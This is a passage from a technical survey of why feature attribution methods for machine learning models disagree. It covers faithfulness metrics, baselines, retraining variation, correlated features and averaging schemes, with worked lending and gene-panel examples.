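Attention weights control how much a transformer's tokens draw on one another, and they can be used as a simple attribution. In a preliminary look at selected sentences, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found only weak and inconsistent correlations between raw attention weights and Shapley interaction values, which measure the joint effect of several tokens.

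Unlike a classifier's prediction, each token that a language model generates depends on both the user's prompt and the text the model has already written. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns against treating a high score on an already generated token as an answer to a question about the prompt. Two attributions may disagree simply because one spreads credit over the prompt and the generated text, while the other covers only the prompt.

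The same work describes a problem with integrated gradients in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. As the input moves along the line from the baseline, the selection of sub-networks can switch abruptly. If the program recomputes the selection at every point, the sum of the scores differs from the required total by a large and unstable amount. Holding the selection fixed makes the gap much smaller. Two analysts who run integrated gradients on the same model and prompt can therefore get different scores because of a setting that neither reports.

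*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows the top 10% of tokens that several methods select in film reviews for Llama, a family of generative models. In a favourable review, a method called Grad-ELLM picks out "engrossing" and "never boring", while the others match the main cues less consistently. In an unfavourable review, some methods highlight the isolated word "positive" and miss the phrase that makes the review negative. These illustrations cannot show how common such differences are. They also make it easy to prefer whichever highlight looks sensible, although a model may well react to the isolated word.

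### Experiments with a known answer

When methods disagree, researchers can tell which one is wrong only in cases where they know what a correct attribution would look like.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained models on an unsolvable task. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random commas and full stops, and gave each sequence a random label. Position and punctuation carry no information about the label, so over many sequences each of the 20 positions should receive the highest attribution score about equally often. They trained BERT and the more recent ModernBERT ten times each and applied six attribution methods.

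The measure of bias was the Jensen–Shannon distance from an even spread, which is 0 for an even spread and at most 1. For ModernBERT on commas and full stops, the distance was 0.07 for LIME, 0.16 for integrated gradients and 0.66 for the plain gradient. The models were the same in each case, so the differences must come from the methods.

In all six combinations of model and artificial dataset, the method whose positions differed most from those of the others was also furthest from an even spread. Kamp and colleagues cautiously take this as a sign that an outlying method is more likely to be unreliable. However, the pattern is partly geometric, because if five methods spread their top scores fairly evenly, a sixth method's distance from them will be close to its distance from an even spread. If five methods shared a bias, the unbiased one would be the outlier. A model that has learned nothing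 about the labels may also react more strongly to its first token than to the rest, in which case a high gradient score for that token is faithful to the model.

A second experiment used real sentences and a task that both models learned almost perfectly. Each positive text contained three sentences that state a cause. The dataset included every set of three in all six orders, so a sentence with a stronger causal signal than the other two appeared equally often in first, second and third place. The outlying method was again the most biased on positive texts, but it was integrated gradients for BERT and Partition SHAP for ModernBERT, so a user cannot solve the problem by always avoiding the same method.

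In tabular data, simulation can supply the size of each true effect. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated outcomes from a sum of separate feature effects plus random noise:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 g(X_1) + \dots + \beta_p g(X_p) + \varepsilon$$

They varied the shape g (linear, piecewise linear or with jumps), the strengths βⱼ, the scaling of numerical features and the encoding of categories. For most settings they trained 200 networks with 12 features. For each feature, they then measured the correlation between its scores and its true effects βⱼg(xⱼ) across 1,000 test inputs. In a separate test with 20 features, only 10 of which affected the outcome, they counted how often those 10 had the largest scores.

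| Methods | Scores follow the true effects | Relevant features rank above irrelevant ones |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | no | almost perfectly for linear effects; SmoothGrad struggles with categories |
| Gradient times input | well for linear effects, worse for others | poorly for nonlinear effects |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, baseline at the feature means | yes | with clear weaknesses |
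| DeepSHAP, expected gradients | yes, and slightly better for weak effects | most reliably |

(DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network's layers. DeepSHAP and expected gradients average such comparisons over many baselines.)

The gradient is bound to fail the test in the middle column because a feature with a linear effect has the same derivative for every input, so the derivative cannot rise and fall with the feature's value. The gradient does well in the last column because an irrelevant feature has a derivative near zero everywhere.

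Preprocessing affected the results mainly by moving the baseline. When Koenen and Wright centred each numerical feature on its mean and scaled it to unit variance, most methods gave similar results. The exceptions were the plain gradient methods and one method that treats positive and negative contributions unequally. Without centring, methods with a baseline of zero performed worse, especially for nonlinear effects. Setting the baseline to each feature's mean largely fixed this for the methods that allow it.

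Changing the baseline can reverse the ranking of features for one input even when each feature's scores correlate perfectly across inputs. Suppose a model returns x₁ + x₂, where x₁ averages 0 and x₂ averages 2. For the input (1, 2.5), a baseline of zero gives scores of 1 and 2.5, so x₂ ranks first. Using the averages as the baseline gives 1 and 0.5, so x₁ ranks first. Yet the two scores of x₂ differ by exactly 2 for every input, so their correlation across inputs is 1. Koenen and Wright likewise found that methods often ranked the features of one COMPAS defendant differently. Except for the plain gradient methods, however, the methods' scores for each feature correlated strongly across defendants.

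They conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement. This is convincing for the models they simulated, but the simulated features are independent and do not interact, which excludes two of the causes discussed earlier. The true effects also describe the simulated data, not the trained network. For effects with jumps, the networks explained only about 60% of the variance in the outcome, so a score could describe the network correctly and still miss the true effect. Some of the unexplained variance is due to noise in the outcome.

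### Choosing by a faithfulness score

The true effects of features in real models are not known, so analysts often use a faithfulness score instead. They change the features that an attribution ranks highly and check whether the prediction changes too. Different scores can rank different attributions as best, so this doesn't always settle disagreements.

Two widely used scores can disagree even on a very simple model. Sufficiency is the drop in the output when only the selected features remain, and a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when only the selected features are missing, and a large drop is good. Suppose a model starts from a risk of 0.1, adds 0.5 if the applicant has low savings or an empty checking account (one is enough), and adds 0.3 for a large loan. An applicant with all three problems gets 0.9. Two candidate explanations each name a single feature:

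| Explanation | Output with only this feature | Sufficiency | Output without it | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low savings | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Large loan | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Low savings scores highest on sufficiency, and the large loan scores highest on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because low savings alone would account for most of the risk, but removing it doesn't change the risk as long as the checking account is empty.

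Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three common criteria. The third is infidelity, the average squared gap between the change in output that an attribution predicts and the actual change. Infidelity depends on which changes the analyst tries, with tiny changes favoring the gradient and large ones favoring methods with a distant baseline. Han and colleagues found much the same for their own tests.

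Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, measured the problem on five tabular datasets. They combined KernelSHAP, Deep SHAP and integrated gradients with four baselines each, added random attributions as a control, and ranked all of them by three scores:

- PGI adds noise to the top-k features and averages the absolute change in the prediction.
- Ablation disturbs features in order of importance and records how fast the model's performance falls.
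- Bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of a method's attributions with the shapes produced by the other methods.

The rank correlations showed little consensus. Barr and colleagues then tested the scores themselves on a logistic regression, for which they knew the correct attributions. They shuffled a growing share of the attributions between inputs, so a good score should have fallen steadily. Only ablation did, while bottleneck distance hardly changed until more than half of the attributions had been shuffled, and PGI did not change consistently in one direction.

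PGI's rankings also depended on its settings. On a spam dataset with 57 features, the baseline that PGI ranked first for integrated gradients changed at k = 12 and again at k = 42. With Gaussian noise, PGI ranked the random attributions above those from one of the real baselines.

The paper's list of winners shows more agreement. PGI and ablation have the same top three attributions, in the same order, on all five datasets, and only bottleneck distance differs. Some of the totals that Barr and colleagues give for the list do not match its entries, so it may contain an error. If the list is right, PGI and ablation disagree mainly about the lower ranks, which matter less to someone who wants the best attribution. Bottleneck distance is also an odd measure of faithfulness, because it favors attributions that are similar to the other candidates. Barr and colleagues point out that if most candidates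 are poor, it will probably select a poor one.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can fail to reveal a method's bias. In the random-label experiment, Kamp and colleagues found that both scores were close to zero for nearly every method, including the gradient, which was strongly biased toward certain positions. The models had learned nothing, so removing tokens barely changed their predictions, whichever tokens a method had picked.

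For generative models, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that its new method scores highest on softened versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency for every model and task, including the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Integrated gradients often scores low or below zero. Because the ranking comes from the paper that introduced the method and chose the metrics, it is weak evidence that the method would also score highest on other metrics.

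Faithfulness tests also disagree on explanations written in ordinary sentences. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two such tests gave opposite results for 48% of the explanations that four language models wrote for a set of common-sense questions.

One response is to test the faithfulness metrics themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. Measuring this can expose a useless metric. But it requires knowing beforehand which explanation is more faithful, and in the savings example that depends on what "faithful" means.

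Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation should determine which method is used. They examine the notices in which American lenders must state the principal reasons for refusing credit. One bank has proposed choosing among fixed-length lists of reasons by the average Shapley-type contribution of the reasons on each list. In their view, the legal setting supports some of the choices in this procedure and leaves others open.

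In the savings example, comprehensiveness is more useful to an applicant who asks what to change, because raising her savings alone would not lower her risk score. An auditor who asks whether low savings alone can produce a high score needs sufficiency. A faithfulness score can therefore help an analyst who has already settled on a question, but without one she can usually find a score to support the attribution she prefers.

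### Training models so that methods agree

The other way out is to change the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained neural networks to predict well and to have similar attributions under two methods. Their training objective has the form

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{prediction error} + \lambda\times\text{disagreement}$$

The disagreement term falls as the gradient and integrated gradients attributions become more correlated in both score and rank. A larger λ gives agreement more weight.

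It worked, and not only for the two methods in the objective. On a dataset of Californian house prices, with λ = 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and integrated gradients rose from 87% to 96% on new data. Between SmoothGrad and LIME, which played no part in training, it rose from 56% to 79%. The cost in accuracy depended on the dataset:

| Test accuracy (%) | Linear model | Ordinary network | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
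|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| California Housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

Schwarzschild and colleagues call the loss in performance acceptable because the networks still beat a linear model. That standard is generous on California Housing, where the ordinary network is only 3.3 points better than the linear model and training for agreement at λ = 0.5 removes 1.7 of those points. A lender who would lose about half of that advantage might do better to use the linear model, whose coefficients are easy to read.

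More agreement could also mean that the attributions have become uninformative in the same way. To test this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added as many random features as there were real ones, retrained the networks and counted how often a random feature reached the top five. With random attributions, this would happen more than 98% of the time. On Electricity, training for agreement reduced the rate for all six methods. On Bank Marketing, SmoothGrad's rate fell from 43% to 0.1%. On California Housing, however, the rate rose for five of the six methods, and for SHAP it went from 9% to 20%. The attributions still contain information, since they usually separate real features from noise, but the test does not check whether they put the real features in the right order.

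The networks trained for agreement also became closer to linear. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so methods measure the same slope whether they use points near the input or further away. But when Schwarzschild and colleagues made other networks more linear with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, agreement hardly improved. One probable reason is that the methods rank features differently even in an exactly linear model, as they do in logistic regression.

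Agreement between methods is poor evidence that an attribution is correct if the model was trained to produce that agreement. An analyst would then expect the methods to agree whether or not their shared ranking answers her question. On an ordinary model, agreement between two methods with different weaknesses is informative because they could have disagreed.

The training may still make a model easier to explain. If the model's slope changes less between the baseline and the input, the gradient will predict the effect of larger changes more accurately. An analyst can check this by changing one feature at a time, rerunning the model and comparing the results with the attribution's predictions. But the attributions would describe the retrained model and would not explain why the old one refused Alice.

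## Retraining experiments and a theorem on correlated features

Lenders retrain their models regularly, for example when new loan records arrive, and retraining can change Alice's attribution even if the lender keeps the same attribution method.

Suppose a lender's data contain income twice, once from the application form (x₁) and once from the tax return (x₂), and the two columns are nearly identical. The models 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ then give almost the same output for every applicant. But for an applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and a baseline of (0, 0), their exact marginal Shapley values are very different:

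| Model | Score of form income | Score of tax income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2x₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Researchers call this model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The three models fit the data almost equally well, so something other than fit determines which one the lender gets.

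In gradient boosting, chance often determines this. Boosting builds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier trees, and every split uses the feature that reduces the error most. When two columns are nearly identical, tiny differences between the training rows determine which one gives the better first split. Many users train each tree on only a random subset of the rows, so the chosen column can change with the seed. Once the first tree has used tax income, form income reduces the remaining error less, because the two columns contain mostly the same information. The column used first therefore tends to be used in more of the later splits too.

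### The theorem and its assumption

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem. It concerns global importance, which gives each feature j a single score φⱼ(f) for the whole model f, usually its average absolute SHAP value over many inputs. The theorem uses three definitions for a ranking of the features:

- A ranking is faithful to f if it puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
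- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

"Complete" here is unrelated to the completeness property of SHAP and integrated gradients. "Faithful" has a narrower meaning than usual, since it requires only that the ranking follow the model's scores, even if those scores reflect the model poorly.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, there are models f and f′ that rank them in opposite orders. Suppose some ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Completeness requires it to put one of the two features above the other, say j above k, and stability requires the same order for both models. But k has the higher score in one of the models, so a faithful ranking must put k above j for that model, which is a contradiction.

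Caraker and colleagues verified the proof with the proof checker Lean. It is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. The argument uses neither correlation nor accuracy. If two models order two features differently, no single ranking without ties can match both, whether the models are good or bad. In an appendix, Caraker and colleagues themselves call the version with one fixed ranking "trivially impossible".

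Equally accurate models can rank two features in opposite orders if swapping the features' columns leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Given a model that scores the two features unequally, swapping its two inputs produces a model with the same expected accuracy and the two scores exchanged. If the training algorithm also treats the columns alike, either order is equally likely. The assumption that equally accurate models disagree is therefore safe for exactly interchangeable features. Real features are rarely that similar, so experiments have to test whether it holds for them.

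The short proof also works for an attribution of one prediction, if two models rank the features oppositely on that input. Caraker and colleagues also argue that rankings for individual inputs are, on average, at least as unstable as global ones. Scores for individual inputs do vary more between models than their averages do, but the gap between two features' scores may also be much wider for an individual input. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are retired and half have jobs. Pensions score 0.30 and wages 0.10 for retired applicants, and the scores are reversed for those with jobs. Both features average 0.20, so a tiny change in training can reverse the global ranking without changing the ranking for any applicant.

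### How unequally boosting divides the credit

For boosting, Caraker and colleagues also derive how much more importance the early winner gets than another feature with which it has correlation ρ:

$$\frac{\varphi_{\text{first}}}{\varphi_{\text{other}}} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

The idea is that the first feature already accounts for a share ρ² of the other's variance, leaving 1 − ρ² for the other to contribute. At ρ = 0.9, the ratio is therefore 1/0.19, or about 5.26. The derivation assumes that importance is proportional to the number of splits and that the splits follow this pattern. Lean checked that the ratio follows from these assumptions, but it can't check whether real trees satisfy them.

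In simulations, they usually didn't. Caraker and colleagues trained XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, with 30 seeds per setting and compared the numbers of splits within groups of five correlated features:

| Correlation | Formula | One split per tree | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
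| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

The formula greatly overstates the imbalance at high correlations. One reason is that a single split captures only part of a feature's information, about 64% of the variance if the feature is normally distributed. If each tree captures a share α of the variance, the ratio becomes 1/(1 − αρ²). With α = 0.6, this gives 1.95 at ρ = 0.9, close to the 1.99 measured for trees with one split. No value of α fits the deepest trees, whose ratio is above 2 even at a correlation of 0.3.

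The ratio also depends on the type of model. A random forest trains its trees independently, so being selected in an early tree gives a feature no advantage in later ones, and the ratio should approach 1 as the number of trees grows. For the Lasso, the paper gives an infinite ratio at any positive correlation, on the grounds that the Lasso keeps one feature from each group and drops the rest. This claim is too strong, because with a light penalty the Lasso keeps two moderately correlated features if each adds information.

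### How often rankings flip

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on measurements of 569 breast tumours. Two of the 30 features, the worst perimeter and the worst area, have a correlation of 0.98. Their order of importance had a flip rate of 48% across seeds, close to the 50% expected from random ordering. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, flipped only 2% of the time because one feature was clearly more important.

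Some of the variation in this experiment came from using different patients. Each seed also selected different test patients, and the analysis averaged the SHAP values over them. In this setup, 162 of the 435 feature pairs had a flip rate above 10%. When the training and test patients stayed the same, the number fell to 102.

When every XGBoost tree could use every row and column, 50 seeds gave 50 identical rankings. Anyone who changes the seed without turning on random subsampling will therefore get the same model each time and may mistake this for stability. Different training rows can still change the ranking. With the seed fixed and a different 80% of the rows used for each of 50 models, 45 pairs were unstable, compared with 67 when only XGBoost's own subsampling varied.

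Small neural networks varied more than boosted trees on the tumour data, with 380 of the 435 pairs unstable. KernelSHAP's sampling error explains little of this, because 20 reruns on one network, each with a new background of 50 rows, made only 47 pairs unstable. Hwang and colleagues also found that training usually caused more variation than sampling on small datasets, but less on large ones. The tumour result also partly reflects the use of global scores, because averaging over many patients removes much of the sampling error.

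High correlation alone does not cause flips. On 32,581 loans from the lending platform Lending Club, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and no correlated pair was unstable. It is less clear how different two features must be to prevent flips. With a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients that differ by 0.2, one of the paper's simulations has a flip rate of 48% and another has no flips.

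Conditional Shapley values reduce the changes but do not prevent them. Suppose the two incomes are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. For the applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the model 2x₁ gives conditional scores of 1.1 and 0.9, and 2x₂ gives 0.9 and 1.1. The order still flips, but each score moves by 0.2 instead of 2. Caraker and colleagues found no benefit from changing the SHAP setting for features with equal effects, but they acknowledge that the setting they tested does not compute true conditional values.

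### The survey of 77 datasets

Caraker and colleagues measured how common the problem is by training 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They looked at feature pairs with a correlation above 0.5 and called a pair unstable if the less common order of the two features occurred in more than 10% of the models, or at least three of the 20. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) had at least one unstable pair. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

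A dataset counts toward the 68% if it has a single unstable pair of features, even if both are near the bottom of the ranking. Datasets with many features have more pairs, so they are more likely to be counted. The result therefore does not support the claim in the paper's introduction that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets.

The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound because testing only 20 models can miss unstable pairs. It gives the chance of detecting an unstable pair as 32% in one place and about 60% in another. According to its appendix, the first figure applies to pairs whose less common order has a true rate of 10% across models, and the second to pairs with a true rate of 15%. Testing 20 models can also wrongly count a pair as unstable. The chance of this is 7.5% for a pair with a true rate of 5%, and 79% for at least one of 20 such pairs if they are independent.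 The true figure could therefore be lower or higher than 68%.

The survey also used only one type of model and one group of settings. With three different settings on eight of the datasets, between 50% and 75% of those eight had an unstable pair. Instability is therefore common among public benchmark datasets with correlated features, but the survey didn't measure how common it is in carefully prepared data at a bank or hospital.

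### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose a method called DASH, which gives up completeness. The analyst trains several models with different seeds, averages each feature's importance over them, and reports a tie when the data cannot separate two features. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the flip rate within correlated groups was 18.7% for single models and 3.7% for averages of 25. Repeating the SHAP calculation on resampled data for a single model gave a flip rate of 18.8%, because the variation came from training.

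The number of models required depends on two quantities. Let Δ be the average difference between two features' scores, and σ the standard deviation of that difference across retrained models. By the same reasoning as for sampling error, the averaged scores are in the wrong order with probability Φ(−Δ√M/σ), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For a 5% risk, Δ√M/σ must equal 1.645, which gives

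$$M_{\min} = 1.645^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With σ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.02, this is 2.71 × 0.0025/0.0004 = 16.9, so the analyst needs 17 models. A single model would give the wrong order 34% of the time. If Δ were 0.01, she would need 68 models, and if Δ were zero, no number of models would be enough.

She doesn't know σ and Δ in advance, and the paper suggests estimating them from five models. In this example, the estimate of Δ has a standard error of 0.022, larger than Δ itself, so she could easily end up using far too few models or far too many.

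A tie may mean only that the analyst trained too few models to tell the features apart. Averages of real scores are almost never exactly equal, so the analyst declares a tie when the mean difference is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero. With the 17 models above, a typical difference is 1.65 standard errors, and the analyst would declare a tie about 60% of the time even though the features differ. Reducing this to 20% takes about 49 models.

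For the worst perimeter and worst area of the tumours, the flip rate was 45% with averages of ten models, 30% with 25 and zero with 50. The zero is probably an artefact, because the experiment had only 50 models and so every average of 50 was identical. According to the formula, this pair needs about 120 models, and an average of 50 would still have the wrong order about 14% of the time.

Averaging over seeds does not remove the biases of the attribution method. Kamp and colleagues trained language models on random labels and combined the attributions from ten seeds. They still found systematic preferences for certain positions that random noise could not explain.

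### Gene panels that depend on the settings

The formula treats each retrained model as a random draw from one population. The analyst defines that population by choosing the training settings, and her choice can change the average itself.

In the income example, a penalty on squared coefficients favours x₁ + x₂, for which the penalty is 1² + 1² = 2, over 2x₁, for which it is 2² = 4. Such a setting can decide between equally accurate models without any randomness. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, studied how this penalty affects logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. The study divided patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas into training and test sets in 100 different ways and fitted a model with each of 100 penalty strengths on every split. Within a split, the 100 models differ only in the penalty strength.

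Average accuracy was 98.4%, and the strong-penalty and weak-penalty groups differed by only 0.21 percentage points, but the groups relied on partly different genes. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes of the strong-penalty group in 73 of the 100 splits and never among those of the weak-penalty group. CCK was in the top 50 of the strong-penalty group in 2 splits and of the weak-penalty group in 87.

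Bensmail then simulated researchers who try ten penalty strengths on ten splits, average the 100 attributions and publish the top 50 genes. On average, a panel shared 41 of its 50 genes with the most similar of the 100 models. The range of penalties the researcher had tried mostly determined which model was closest. Over 350 simulated researchers, the rank correlation between the centre of the range and the penalty of the closest model was 0.92. With a conventional range, none of 50 panels included HMGCS2.

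The choice also affected which genes a researcher would study next. After removing 25 genes that all the models had in common, Bensmail compared the top ten candidates from each of two penalty ranges on the same splits. The two lists shared an average of 2.4 genes, although the two groups of models differed in accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points.

Averaging more models from the same range would not correct this. The average would move closer to its target quantity, but that quantity depends partly on the range, much as the target of SHAP depends partly on a deliberately chosen background. The averaged panel also may not describe any of the individual models. In 43 of 50 cases, it combined genes typical of strong penalties with genes typical of weak ones more fully than any model in the average did.

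The mismatch was larger when Bensmail reconstructed a published workflow for predicting tumours' resistance to radiation from 22,835 genes. Bensmail retrained the model 20 times on different samples of 915 tumours, and on average two models shared about nine of their top 50 genes. The top-50 list closest to the averaged 50-gene panel contained 23 of the panel's genes, and no gene on the panel appeared in all 20 lists.

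Each model's attributions had been computed on its own test patients, so a further check separated the effect of the model from the effect of the patients. The top-50 lists had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.887 for one model on two separate groups of 40 patients, compared with 0.108 for two models on the same 40 patients. Differences between the models therefore caused nearly all of the disagreement.

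Correlated genes may explain the results in both datasets. In the tumour data, replacing the genes with uncorrelated combinations of them removed the division between strong and weak penalties, but Bensmail notes that this also discarded much of the original information. Changing only the seed had little effect on boosted trees there, whose SHAP attributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.984, where 1 means the same direction. This is compatible with the many flips that Caraker and colleagues found, since small changes can swap the ranks of features with close scores.

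### Language models trained with different seeds

In text, how much attributions vary between training runs depends on whether the evidence for a class is a word that an attribution can highlight. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 language models for each task, using RoBERTa for English and CamemBERT for French. The seed controlled the order of the training texts, which parts of the network were temporarily switched off during training, and the starting weights of the final classification layer. They kept models with no significant difference in accuracy and explained only texts on which all of these models predicted the same label.

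Their attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes a prediction's score back through the network to the words and involves no random sampling. To measure stability, they correlated each model's word scores with the average scores of the other models. The correlation would be 1 for identical attributions and about 0 for random ones.

In the simplest task, every sentence had ten words and contained either "John" or "James", and the name determined the class. All models classified the sentences perfectly, and stability was close to 1. Shuffling the words in the training sentences reduced stability slightly. Then Loncour and colleagues replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The models still classified every sentence correctly, but stability for that class fell to about 0.7.

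A likely reason is that the method can score only words that are present. If "John" is present, its large score dominates the correlation, and small differences between the other words' scores hardly matter. If it's missing, the correlation depends only on those other scores. The value near 1 shows that the models agree on the decisive word, but not necessarily on the order of the rest.

Stability also differed between real tasks. Attributions were more stable for sorting abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics (99.8% accuracy) than for sorting French press articles into news and opinion (about 96%). Loncour and colleagues suspect that the vocabulary of the abstracts separates the classes more clearly. The texts also differed in length and language, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause.

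### Averaging over different types of model

Retraining with new seeds keeps the type of model the same. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, averaged attributions from three types: a neural network, a random forest and a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which predicts the most common class among similar training examples. For each input, they scaled the three attributions to the same length and took the mean. They measured robustness as the average rank correlation between the attributions of an input and those of slightly altered copies with the same predictions, in per cent:

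| Dataset | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | Neural network | Average attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 61.1 | 88.7 | 85.0 | 74.6 |
| Bank marketing | 52.3 | 73.5 | 78.7 | 65.8 |
| Home equity credit | 71.0 | 80.6 | 84.2 | 77.9 |
| Breast cancer | 83.3 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 84.9 |
| White wine | 69.6 | 66.6 | 93.0 | 66.7 |

The average attribution was never the most robust, and on every dataset it scored below the mean of the three separate results. Vascotto and colleagues see the average as a conservative explanation that takes several models into account. These scores are weak support for that view because they measure sensitivity to changes in the input, not whether the average would stay similar after retraining.

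They also tested whether robust attributions occur mainly where the three models agree on the prediction. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and the average attribution scored about 0.6 on three datasets, 0.5 on the wine data and 0.92 on the cancer data. The cancer score rests on only four test cases in which the models disagreed.

Each type of model had its own attribution method, so the average mixes training variation with disagreement between methods. The average can also hide a feature that all the models use. Vascotto and colleagues point out that scores of 1, 1 and −2 average to zero, the same as for a feature that no model uses.

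### When training variation is an error

For the income models, it is unfair to call the attributions unstable, because the model has changed and a faithful attribution should change with it. Raising x₁ by 1 while x₂ stays fixed raises the output of 2x₁ by 2 and leaves the output of 2x₂ unchanged, as their scores indicate. An attribution that was the same for both models would be wrong about at least one of them.

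The objection is weaker when the attribution changes but the classifier's decisions do not. Bensmail also trained neural networks that differed only in their seed. In 79 of the 100 patient splits, a small group of about three networks in 100 had SHAP attributions that pointed largely in the opposite direction from the others. SHAP was explaining the network's raw score for one class, but the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two classes' raw scores. Adding the same amount to both scores can therefore change the attribution without changing any prediction. LIME's attributions, which explained the probabilities, showed no such group.

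Whether training variation counts as an error depends on what the user wants to claim:

| Claim | What the attribution must estimate | Is training variation an error? |
|---|---|---|
| This model refused Alice because of her income | the scores for the deployed model | no |
| The lender's next model will probably use income in the same way | the average and spread over retrained models | yes, and averaging reduces it |
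| Income helps to predict default in these data | what accurate models of many kinds have in common | yes, and seeds alone can understate it |
| Low income causes default | an effect in the world | yes, but removing it is not enough |

Averaging can create an error in a claim about the deployed model. If the lender uses 2x₁, the correct scores are 2 and 0, while the average over 2x₁ and 2x₂ is 1 and 1. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues, 43.2% of 6,602 rejected loan applicants had a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used. Each reason may have been correct for its own model. The paper's proposed notice, which names two correlated features as joint reasons, would be inaccurate if the deployed model used only one of them.

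Reporting the total attribution for both incomes avoids the conflict, because the sum is 2 for all three models. Caraker and colleagues also recommend group totals. A total doesn't tell an applicant which of the two incomes the model would respond to, but that matters only if she can change one without the other.

The same distinction applies to audits. Caraker and colleagues compare a SHAP audit for discrimination to a coin flip if a feature closely related to a protected characteristic, such as a postcode, correlates with another feature of similar importance. That comparison applies to auditors who each train their own copy of the model. Auditors who examine the deployed model, with enough computation and the same baseline, will get the same scores. The choice of model can also affect applicants. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) argues that people face different recourse,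 or routes to a better decision, under tree-based and linear models, even when both classify them identically.

A single model is one of many possible sources of evidence about the data, and retraining it with 25 seeds under the same settings adds only evidence of the same kind, which can miss relevant features. In the gene study, HMGCS2 was missing from every panel made with the conventional range of penalties, although laboratory studies of other patients had found less of its protein in colorectal tumours than in normal tissue.

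Retraining alone cannot support a claim about causes. Even if every accurate model ranked tax income first, the ranking could reflect how the lender recorded the data or how the penalty works. If the two income columns always agree, retraining cannot show which one matters, and the lender would need to look at applicants for whom they differ.

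## Experiments that change the input slightly

An attribution can change completely when the input changes only slightly, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a lender's risk score is the larger of two ratios, a for the requested loan and b for existing debts, so f(a, b) = max(a, b). Applicants at (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) both get a score of 1.00. The gradient is (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second, because only the larger ratio affects the score.

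| Method | Scores at (1.00, 0.99) | Scores at (0.99, 1.00) | Change in scores ÷ change in input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | 5.6 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 1 |

Integrated gradients doesn't help here, because a is the larger ratio all the way from (0, 0) to (1.00, 0.99). SmoothGrad averages the gradient over random points around the applicant, and at this noise level a is larger at 53% of these points. Shapley values change least because they depend on the scores with one or both ratios set to zero, and those scores hardly differ between the two applicants.

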